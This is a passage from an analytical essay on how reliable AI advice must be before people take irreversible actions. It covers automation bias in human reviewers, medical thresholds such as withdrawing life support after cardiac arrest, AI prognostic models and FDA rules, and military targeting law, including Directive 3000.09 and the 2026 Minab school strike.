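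Jovchevski and colleagues would not call that automation bias. On their account, a reviewer with an unreasonable workload has no real chance to check, and the fault lies in how the institution uses the system. This is a fair way to assign blame, but it does not change a. The earlier research they draw on lists workload and time limits among the influences on automation bias, and finds more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis.

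Good advisers create a different problem, because their errors are rare. In the experiments above, the advice was often wrong 30% to 50% of the time. Suppose instead that an adviser is right 99% of the time and a reviewer, judging independently, is right 90% of the time. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree about 108 times. The reviewer will be right in only 9 of those, and a reviewer who learns this from experience will stop objecting.

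The reviewers' objections may still be worth heeding. When a reviewer and the adviser disagree, the odds are 11 to 1 that the adviser is right, so stopping the action is better whenever the loss ratio is above 11. An institution that judges reviewers by how often their objections are correct will discourage them from stopping actions they should stop.

### Remedies for uncritical approval

The largest improvement in these experiments came from paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, this lowered the share of wrong advice that participants followed from 80.0% to 57.7%, and they followed right advice slightly more often. With an adviser that is wrong in 5% of cases, the rate of wrong actions would fall from 4% to 2.9%. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it cannot show which of them mattered.

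Feedback seems to work less well when reviewers have to infer the adviser's mistake from a series of outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 doctors 60 imaginary patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Although the doctors saw each outcome immediately, they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and at the end still judged it more effective in the first group. In a second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, and the doctors failed to notice. They had no other information about the patients, which made the labels hard to ignore. For many irreversible actions, such as withdrawing life support, reviewers would get less feedback than these doctors did.

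Raising the stakes for the person reviewing the advice has had little effect. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 85 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Some of them lost 80 cents of a bonus for each mistake in one set of reviews and 10 cents in another. When the loss was larger, they were very slightly better at accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice, but their accuracy stayed at 48% to 49%. Introzzi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found that larger payments made people take longer without noticeably improving their accuracy. Losing 80 cents is far less serious than causing someone's death, so these results do not rule out that doctors take more care with real patients.

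Another approach is to have reviewers decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, but it does not always lead to better decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases, with an AI giving its analysis either before or after theirs. The doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant, but the doctors did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first.

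The two findings are compatible. The AI alone scored 87% in that trial, so a doctor who stuck with a first opinion would often have rejected good advice. Rejecting good advice lowers an average score as much as following bad advice does. If a wrong action does far more harm than a right one does good, an institution can reasonably accept a lower average in return for fewer wrong actions.

The order also affected the AI. When it went second, its suggestions included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. An institution that wants two independent opinions therefore has to collect both before sharing either.

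Explanations of an AI's advice help people catch its errors less than one might expect. In a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A highlighted patch on a scan shows where the system found something, but the doctor still has to judge what it is.

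A citation can mislead a reviewer, even though it ought to be easier to check. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors rated whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong, doctors abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI's answer, compared with 2 of 25 if they saw no support. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random and a plausible wrong answer may make its source look more convincing. Doctors also accepted right advice more often when they thought a source supported it, in 77% of cases instead of 34%. Removing citations would therefore be a mistake, but a reviewer should not treat an apparently relevant source as independent confirmation.

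Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that question reviewers about their reasoning or give them reasons to doubt the recommendation, but they do not test these tools. A simpler method is to mix recommendations known to be wrong into the reviewer's work and block anyone from carrying them out. Airport security does something similar when it inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. If a reviewer approves 20 of 100 planted errors, the chance that the reviewer approves an error of that kind is about 20%. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking. But the planted errors have to resemble the adviser's real mistakes, or the estimate will be too optimistic.

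### Approval as accountability

Some critics argue that human approval mainly serves to supply someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the responsibility when a system they barely controlled goes wrong. A reviewer who approved 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations above would prevent only 10 wrong actions, and the institution could produce the reviewer's signature for each of the other 40.

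Defenders of human approval can reply that it has value apart from its effect on errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, considers accountability and empathy as aspects of fairness in human oversight. A patient's family may reasonably want a doctor who can explain the decision to withdraw life support and answer for it, even if the doctor is no more accurate than the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise human judgement.

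This is a good reason to have a person judge the case, but a signature alone doesn't show that anyone did. As Jovchevski and colleagues themselves argue, someone who defers to the system has not exercised the judgement the duty requires. Reviewers can be accountable for a decision only if they had the time, evidence and authority to refuse it. Otherwise, the people who chose the adviser and set the workload should be accountable.

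Making reviewers accountable may not make them more careful. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of business managers in which the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate use of AI advice. An institution can still keep human approval so that someone is answerable for each decision. But until it has measured how many wrong recommendations its reviewers stop, it should assume in its calculations that they stop none.

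## Medical treatment

The certainty doctors require depends on the decision. They will give antibiotics on a modest suspicion of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but they withdraw life support only when recovery seems almost impossible. The threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain and on the harm a delay would cause, so an AI adviser that is reliable enough for one treatment decision may be far from reliable enough for another.

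### Different bars for different treatments

A patient in septic shock can die within hours, while a needless dose of antibiotics usually does little harm. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines therefore recommend antibiotics within an hour if a patient is in shock, even when sepsis is only possible. If the patient is not in shock, doctors who merely suspect sepsis can investigate for up to three hours first, because waiting reduces the benefit of antibiotics less.

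The same drugs need more justification when withholding them would do less harm. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, describe a healthy 35-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. They calculate the loss ratio at which treatment would make sense at 6%, rather than asking her doctor to supply one. Since 0.94/0.06 is about 16, failing to treat would have to be about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. That seems unlikely when she can start antibiotics as soon as symptoms appear, but it might well be true for a patient with possible septic shock. This method suits an adviser that reports probabilities, because the doctor and patient only have to judge whether the true ratio is above or below a given number.

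Delaying stroke treatment can cause irreversible harm, but doctors still scan the brain for bleeding before giving a clot-dissolving drug. Some patients without a bleed will have a migraine or seizure that looks like a stroke. The American Heart Association and American Stroke Association's 2019 guidelines advise starting the drug rather than waiting for further tests to rule out these conditions, because the drug rarely causes brain bleeding in patients who have them.

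Preventive mastectomy is irreversible but seldom urgent. Women with a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene have roughly a 70% lifetime chance of breast cancer, and removing both breasts lowers that chance by about 90%, to 7%. It therefore takes about 1.6 operations to prevent one cancer. In *When should an effective treatment be used?*, Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001) show how to calculate the largest number of treatments that preventing one bad event can justify. That number depends on how often the treatment does harm and how bad that harm is compared with the event. Every woman who has a preventive mastectomy loses her breasts, so the operation is worthwhile if she considers that loss less than 63% as bad as getting cancer. An AI adviser can estimate her risk and how much the operation would reduce it, but it cannot tell her how bad losing her breasts would be compared with getting cancer.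 Nixon and colleagues use this operation as their example of a loss that is hard to quantify. Her risk in any single year is much lower than 70%, so she can often take time to decide.

Withdrawing life support is also irreversible, and waiting a few more days usually sacrifices little of the gain, so the bar is very high. The *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025) cite a survey of 640 healthcare providers, 51% of whom would accept withdrawal from no more than 0.1% of the patients who might otherwise recover. Suppose that 67% of patients will have a poor outcome and that a test detects half of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one in 1,000 predictions of a poor outcome would be wrong, which would justify withdrawal at loss ratios up to about 1,000. But showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would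 require testing about 3,000 patients who recovered, with no errors among them.

### Predicting a poor outcome after cardiac arrest

The European guidelines tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest and to rule out lingering effects of sedatives. If the patient still does not obey commands, a poor outcome counts as very likely only when at least two of six signs are present:

| Sign | When it counts | What can mislead |
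|---|---|---|
| Neither the pupils nor the corneas react | 72 hours or later | Sedatives |
| The brain's surface does not respond to electrical stimulation of a nerve in either arm | 24 hours or later | Electrical noise from muscles |
| An electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, is flat or shows only bursts | After 24 hours | Sedatives |
| The blood contains more than 60 micrograms per litre of an enzyme that damaged nerve cells release | 48 or 72 hours | Burst red blood cells, which release it too |
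| Continuous jerking lasts at least 30 minutes | Within 72 hours | Lack of an agreed definition |
| A brain scan shows extensive damage | From the first day for some scans, 2 to 7 days for others | Differences between scanners and methods |

The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR, 2026) likewise recommends always combining tests, because no single test is specific enough. If two signs each appear in 5% of patients who would recover, and their errors are independent, both will appear in only 0.25% of those patients. But sedatives can affect both the reflexes and the EEG, so that pair may be weaker evidence than either sign combined with a blood test. The guidelines count every pair equally, which makes it especially important to rule out sedation first.

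Three studies with 1,791 patients tested the 2021 version of the two-sign rule and found no false positives. This is strong evidence, but the 95% intervals for the false positive rate extended as high as 3.7%, so it does not establish the 0.1% rate that most of the surveyed providers wanted. In 2014, the same societies counted a sign among the most reliable if the upper end of this interval was below 5%.

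A single sign can be much less reliable in ordinary use than in specialist studies. *The predictive value of highly malignant EEG patterns* examined 845 patients at 59 sites and found that the EEG patterns in the guidelines had a specificity of only 93%. At the study's base rate, about one in 17 patients with such an EEG had a good outcome. Specificity rose to 97% when doctors also required that the EEG not react to stimulation.

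Demanding so much certainty leaves many cases undecided. Almost half of the patients in the validation studies had no clear prognosis under the 2021 rule, and 21% of that group recovered. The guidelines advise doctors to keep observing such patients. In three studies of patients who woke at least 48 hours after sedation stopped, 73% to 90% had a good outcome, and one patient woke as late as day 23.

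Waiting also harms some patients, who survive in a condition they would not have wanted. In an Italian study, 61 of 195 survivors were in a vegetative state after six months, compared with 1 of 243 in a northern European study where doctors withdrew treatment more often. A rule that required complete certainty would therefore also cause irreversible harm.

### Predictions that cause the outcome

Suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients, 20 of whom would have recovered. If the hospital withdraws life support from all 100, they all die and the test appears to have been right every time. An AI model trained on the hospital's records will then learn that the test is infallible. This self-fulfilling prophecy hides the most serious errors, the 20 wrong predictions that led to avoidable deaths. A 2013 review cited in the European guidelines found that 64 of 73 studies of such predictions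 were at risk of this problem.

To measure the problem, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues compared patients from places with different practices in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (2025). They identified 497 patients in two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than 72 hours after the cardiac arrest, at least partly because they expected severe brain damage. They looked for similar patients among 1,220 people in South Korea and Italy whose doctors had not withdrawn it, matching them on age, length of the arrest, number of unfavourable signs and other factors.

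The results support the two-sign rule. Of the 497 patients, 303 had at least two signs, and none of their matches in either country made a good recovery. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more signs, matched or not, made a good recovery either. Even at the pessimistic upper bound, fewer than 1% of such patients would recover, so the rule could justify withdrawal at loss ratios up to about 137. Between 15% and 25% of the matched patients survived with severe disability.

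When Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients regardless of how many signs they had, 18% of the Korean matches and 26% of the Italian ones had a good outcome, compared with almost none of the patients whose doctors withdrew life support. The article presents these as rates for patients with an uncertain prognosis, but its tables show that about half of the matched patients had two or more signs, and none of those had a good outcome. Among matches with at most one sign, about 37% (55 of 148) in Korea and 46% (43 of 94) in Italy had a good outcome. A poor outcome was therefore only 54% to 63% likely, which would not justify withdrawal at any loss ratio above 1.7.

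The doctors may have known something missing from the records, such as a patient's wishes or another serious illness. The researchers also found matches for only 60% of the patients in Korea and 33% in Italy. Still, unrecorded differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Lagebrant and colleagues also cite a panel of 38 experts that reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients who died after withdrawal. In a third of the cases, the panel agreed that the patient's chance of a good recovery had been more than 1%.

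Some prognostic research remains useful despite the bias. Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, note that the tests perform about as well in countries where withdrawing treatment is uncommon. Developers can similarly guard against the bias by testing an AI model on patients whose doctors continued treatment, like those in the German study by Goetze and colleagues.

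### How AI models compare with the standard

The AI models with published results do not yet justify withdrawing life support on their own. *DeepCRI* (2026) describes one of the most promising, which reads a patient's EEG continuously and gives a prediction only when the signal is clear enough. In internal validation, the model classified 81.7% of patients, detected 49.5% of poor outcomes and never wrongly predicted one. In a separate group of patients, it classified only 59.9% and wrongly predicted one poor outcome, partly because it misread electrical activity from muscles. Its specificity in that group was 98.4%, with a 95% interval from 91.3% to 99.7%, so the actual false positive rate could be almost 9%, well above the 5% limit from 2014.

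A model can also predict a poor outcome before the patient has had time to recover. *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* reports that an earlier EEG model detected 58% of poor outcomes 12 hours after cardiac arrest, with no false positives. An early prediction can help a family prepare, but it is a poor reason to withdraw treatment 60 hours sooner than the guidelines allow, because the prediction may prove wrong in that time.

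Other models are further from the standard. Researchers often summarise their performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a poor outcome gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient with a good one. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of machine learning for brain computed tomography*, combined the results of earlier studies and found an AUC of 0.813 for machine learning on brain scans, compared with 0.755 for manual measurements and 0.832 for a simpler automatic measurement. The model in *Artificial intelligence applied to post-resuscitation ECGs for early prognostication* used heart recordings made at the scene of the arrest. It had an AUC of 0.86 and was right in 80.8% of test cases.

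Some published figures are also too optimistic. Developers often cut a long EEG into short windows and use them at several stages of training. Zadorozhny, Elmer and a colleague at the University of Pittsburgh found that information about a patient's outcome can leak from one stage to the next, so the model performs better in validation than it will with new patients. To prevent this, developers have to keep all of a patient's windows in either the training set or the test set.

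A model could instead supply one of the two signs that the guidelines require, but an AI's reading and a doctor's reading of the same EEG should count as one sign.

### Choosing a model by its net benefit

A high AUC does not show that a model is useful for a particular decision, because it averages over all possible cut-offs. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a better comparison in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). For an action threshold p, they calculate

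net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where n is the number of patients, TP the number for whom the model correctly recommends acting, and FP the number for whom it wrongly does. At the threshold, p/(1 − p) is the loss ratio. The formula therefore gives the average gain per patient, counting each correct action as 1 unit. Doing nothing scores zero. A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of thresholds, so that people with different values can each read off the result at their own.

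Suppose that two models each sort the same 1,000 comatose patients into three risk groups, and that 600 of these patients would have a poor outcome even with continued treatment. The figures are invented:

| Risk group | Model A: poor outcome | Model A: good outcome | Model B: poor outcome | Model B: good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 480 | 20 | 240 | 1 |
| Middle | 90 | 80 | 240 | 159 |
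| Low | 30 | 300 | 120 | 240 |

Model A is much better at telling patients apart overall, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.78. In its high-risk group, though, only 96% of patients have a poor outcome, compared with 99.6% in model B's. If the hospital withdraws life support only from groups whose risk exceeds its threshold, the net benefits are:

| Threshold | Loss ratio | Model A | Model B | Withdrawing from everyone |
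|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −3.00 |
| 98% | 49 | 0 | 0.19 | −19.00 |

At a threshold of 98%, model A is useless because none of its groups reaches that level of certainty. Model B has a net benefit equal to making 191 correct withdrawals per 1,000 patients and no mistaken ones. A hospital that chose model A for its AUC and followed its high-risk label would have a net benefit of −0.50, far worse than having no model.

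Net benefit at a high threshold depends on a few errors. If model B had put five patients who would recover in its high-risk group instead of one, its net benefit at 98% would have fallen just below zero. One error among 400 patients who would recover is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%, or five or six errors, so the hospital should also calculate the net benefit at that rate. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. A decision curve drawn from records that contain self-fulfilling prophecies will make a model look better than it is.

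### Breast screening and simulated diagnosis

In breast screening, a false alarm rarely leads straight to an irreversible step. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious has further scans and, if necessary, a biopsy before any surgery. The bar for recalling her is low because a wrong recall causes anxiety and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed cancer may kill her.

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, with no more false alarms. Cancers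 that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

This trial is good evidence for letting AI decide whether a mammogram needs a second radiologist. The danger in that decision is a missed cancer, which the trial measured directly in real patients. It did not test AI reading mammograms without any radiologist, and it has no bearing on whether an AI should recommend surgery without a biopsy. Finding more cancers also has a downside, since some would never have caused harm and treatment for them is often irreversible.

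Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes Microsoft's study in *Science*, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

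These differences are large, and a doctor facing a puzzling illness would be wise to consult such a system. If the only choice were to act on a diagnosis or do nothing, the system's 83% would justify acting at loss ratios up to 4.9, and the physicians' 36% at ratios up to 0.6. Neither is enough for a treatment with a loss ratio of 10. But a doctor can usually order a test to confirm the diagnosis first, and that test is more useful because the system is better at identifying what to test for.

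The simulation did not include treatment. A correctly diagnosed patient may not benefit from an operation, and a wrong diagnosis may do no harm if both diseases are treated with the same drug. The averages also do not show how often the system was right when it was most confident, which a doctor would need to know before taking an irreversible step.

### Software that a doctor cannot review

American law regulates decision-support software more strictly when a doctor cannot check its reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

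- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as an EEG.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

For the last condition, the FDA expects a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and its validation results. The doctor should also see the patient information used for the recommendation and whether anything important was missing. Software for urgent decisions can fail this condition because the doctor has no time to review this information.

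Software that fails any of the conditions is a medical device, and its developer generally needs the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The evidence required depends on the risk. In effect, evidence about performance replaces the doctor's own review. The models that read EEGs, brain scans and mammograms are all devices because they analyse signals or images, however well their output is explained. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

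The exemption requires that a doctor be able to review a recommendation, but it does not require anyone to review it. The four conditions also do not distinguish between reversible and irreversible treatments. A hospital that uses exempt software for both will have to set the higher bar for irreversible ones itself.

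## Military targeting

An attack on the wrong building cannot be undone. Holding fire can be irreversible too, because a missile launcher left alone may fire an hour later. Targeting resembles the stroke example, in which both treating and waiting could kill, but the people harmed by a wrong attack have no say in the decision. The law of war puts more of the burden on whoever wants to attack.

### How the law of war treats doubt

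The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Under article 50, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as schools and homes. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but many of its rules also bind states as customary law. The Pentagon long disputed that customary law included the presumption, and it added one to its *Law of War Manual* only in July 2023.

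A literal reading of the presumption would forbid almost every attack, because some doubt always remains. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that article 50 covers only substantial doubt that remains after the attacker has assessed the available information. The presumption therefore makes holding fire the default, but it does not specify how much evidence an attacker needs to attack.

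Article 57 adds a duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so the duty is strictest for targets that will still be there tomorrow. Suppose hitting a civilian building loses ten times what hitting a military one gains. If the chance to attack is about to vanish, attacking requires a probability of at least 10/11, or about 91%, that the building is military. If a day's checking would settle the question and preserve 99% of the gain, attacking without the check requires a probability of 99.9%.

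The rule of proportionality forbids attacks that an attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. In terms of gains and losses, harm to bystanders occurs whether or not the attacker has identified the target correctly, so it lowers G, the gain from a right attack, and raises L, the loss from a wrong one. Let A be the military advantage of hitting a real target, W the harm of hitting a wrong one, and C the expected harm to bystanders. G is then A − C and L is W + C, which gives a threshold of (W + C)/(W + A). With A and W both set at 10 units:

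| Expected harm to bystanders | Probability needed to attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 10 or more | No probability is enough |

Lawyers first ask whether the target is a military objective and only then whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, which is a looser test than calculating whether the harm would be greater than the military advantage. But both judgements depend on the same facts. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that an officer who mistakes a school for an empty military building will also expect few civilian deaths, so the attack will seem proportionate.

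### How certain an attacker must be

American policy has described the required certainty in words. In 2013, President Obama's guidance for drone strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. The rules that replaced it in 2017 required only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present, which is also the usual American military standard for identifying a target.

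Neither "near certainty" nor "reasonable certainty" has an official numerical threshold. If near certainty means 99% and reasonable certainty means 90%, reasonable certainty permits ten times as many wrong attacks. Judges who put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt gave answers from 50% to 100%, and officers may differ just as widely.

A strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how a sincere belief can meet the weaker standard and still be wrong. Three days earlier, a bomb at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans. American forces followed a white car for hours, concluded that it was carrying explosives for another attack, and destroyed it. They killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. If the car had been carrying a bomb, stopping it would have brought a large gain that delay would have destroyed, but the forces had overestimated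 the probability that it was carrying one.

Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), argue against a fixed bar. They hold that the legal standard is what a reasonable attacker would do in the circumstances, which depends on factors including the value of the target and the consequences of a mistake. This is close to the threshold formula. For example, a soldier facing what looks like a car bomb can act on less evidence than one planning to bomb a warehouse next month.

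Under this rule, a valuable enough target can justify an attack on very weak evidence. If A is 90 units, W is 10 and no bystanders are nearby, the threshold is 10%. An army could then kill someone nine times more likely to be a civilian than an enemy commander, which would largely defeat the presumption in article 50. The legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque defends a stricter view in *Law and Morality at War* (2017). He requires strong reason to believe that the person is a lawful target, whatever the target's value. His position resembles the minimum standard of evidence for people who hold that some losses may not be traded.

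A numerical minimum for confidence in a target's identity would let commanders, lawyers and later investigators apply the same rule and compare it with the share of past strikes that hit the wrong target. The usual objection is that intelligence seldom comes with a reliable probability, so an officer who needs 95% to approve a strike can enter that figure without evidence for it. A published minimum of 95% might also become a quota, with 50 wrong attacks in every 1,000 treated as compliance.

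These objections are persuasive for a soldier at a checkpoint, who has seconds to decide and nothing to calculate with. They are weaker for software that scores possible targets, because someone has to choose the score at which it flags a person or building. That score is a numerical bar, whether or not the army admits it. The army should record who chose it and why, and check it against the share of flagged targets that turned out to be civilian.

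### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon set American policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve each attack.

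Most of the directive's requirements apply before anyone uses the weapon. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that it will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or request instructions. The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it makes one senior official responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set.

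An autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human input also needs the approval of three senior officials before development and again before use. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets, or to the enemy's expected countermeasures, requires a new review. The new review is sensible because a weapon's good record may not carry over to new conditions.

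The main exemptions from senior review follow the logic of G and L. They include supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle by attacking incoming equipment. A base has seconds to stop a missile, so waiting for review would eliminate the whole gain. But a wrong action can still kill people. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

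The review also does not apply to weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. More importantly, the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, such as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Its AI software searches images and other data for possible targets, and people decide what to attack. The directive would require two rounds of senior approval for a missile that selected a building by itself, but none for software that recommends the same building to an officer who approves it in seconds.

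International rules may leave a similar gap. Countries met at the United Nations in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, the UN's definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in American policy.

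### The revision, the new doctrine and the defence bill

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No revised directive was publicly known by early December, although the Pentagon may have completed one without announcing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is meanwhile planning a new command for drones and robots, which would begin operating by October 2027.

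SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* relays a Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon approved a new joint targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it. By this account, a commander may supervise attacks that AI initiates and veto them, instead of approving each one beforehand. In Baum and Laux's terms, the commander would change from a gate to a switch, and an attack would proceed unless the commander vetoed it. The doctrine's text is not public, and this second-hand account does not show which weapons or situations it covers. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms only that the service has updated its own targeting doctrine to match the joint one.

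Officials describe the human role more firmly than the directive does. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. CNN also reported that the law makes commanders responsible for these decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI.

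Congress has considered writing some limits into law through the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.
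- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The bill also repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS notes, does not specify what that judgment would look like when the military plans attacks with AI.

The records and incident reports could matter more than the general language, because they would let someone measure how often recommendations are wrong. The House committee's version deals more directly with advisers. It would require guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a big change. He said that conventional planning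 involves many people with different expertise who check one another, but that it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its plan.

None of this was law by mid-October. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war in Iran. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

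### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, three missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab. Between 170 and 264 students were there, most of them aged 7 to 12. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved students to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security reports at least 165 dead, including teachers and parents.

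A preliminary American inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, though Trump had at first blamed Iran. Fragments and video suggested that the weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States was known to be using in the war.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, it was separated from the base and gained a fence, public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. Satellite images showed these changes, and the school had been visible online for years, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the building as military. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly took the target's coordinates from that entry without checking it against current information. Press accounts have also described warnings,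 and a note about the site that did not reach the targeters.

Accounts conflict on whether AI contributed to the school strike. American forces used AI in the campaign. They hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and Central Command said that AI tools helped it manage the data. Officials initially told reporters that an AI error was unlikely to have caused the strike, but in September Bloomberg reported that an unreleased military review cited overreliance on AI.

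Both accounts could be true. The mistake in the database was years old, so AI may not have introduced it. But people may have trusted a list more because software had processed it, which is a form of automation bias. Just Security raised this possibility before the review, suggesting that a system such as Maven could have made the old entry seem better supported by analysis than it was. Without the review's text, outsiders cannot tell whether the overreliance it cited concerned this entry, the checking of targets in general or something else.

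Better target-recognition software would not have corrected a false database entry that it used as input. Suppose 0.5% of the buildings in a database change from military to civilian use each year, and nobody updates the entries. After ten years, almost 5% of the entries are wrong, so a list of 1,000 targets contains about 49 civilian buildings. Software that matches every entry to the right coordinates would still guide missiles to those 49 buildings.

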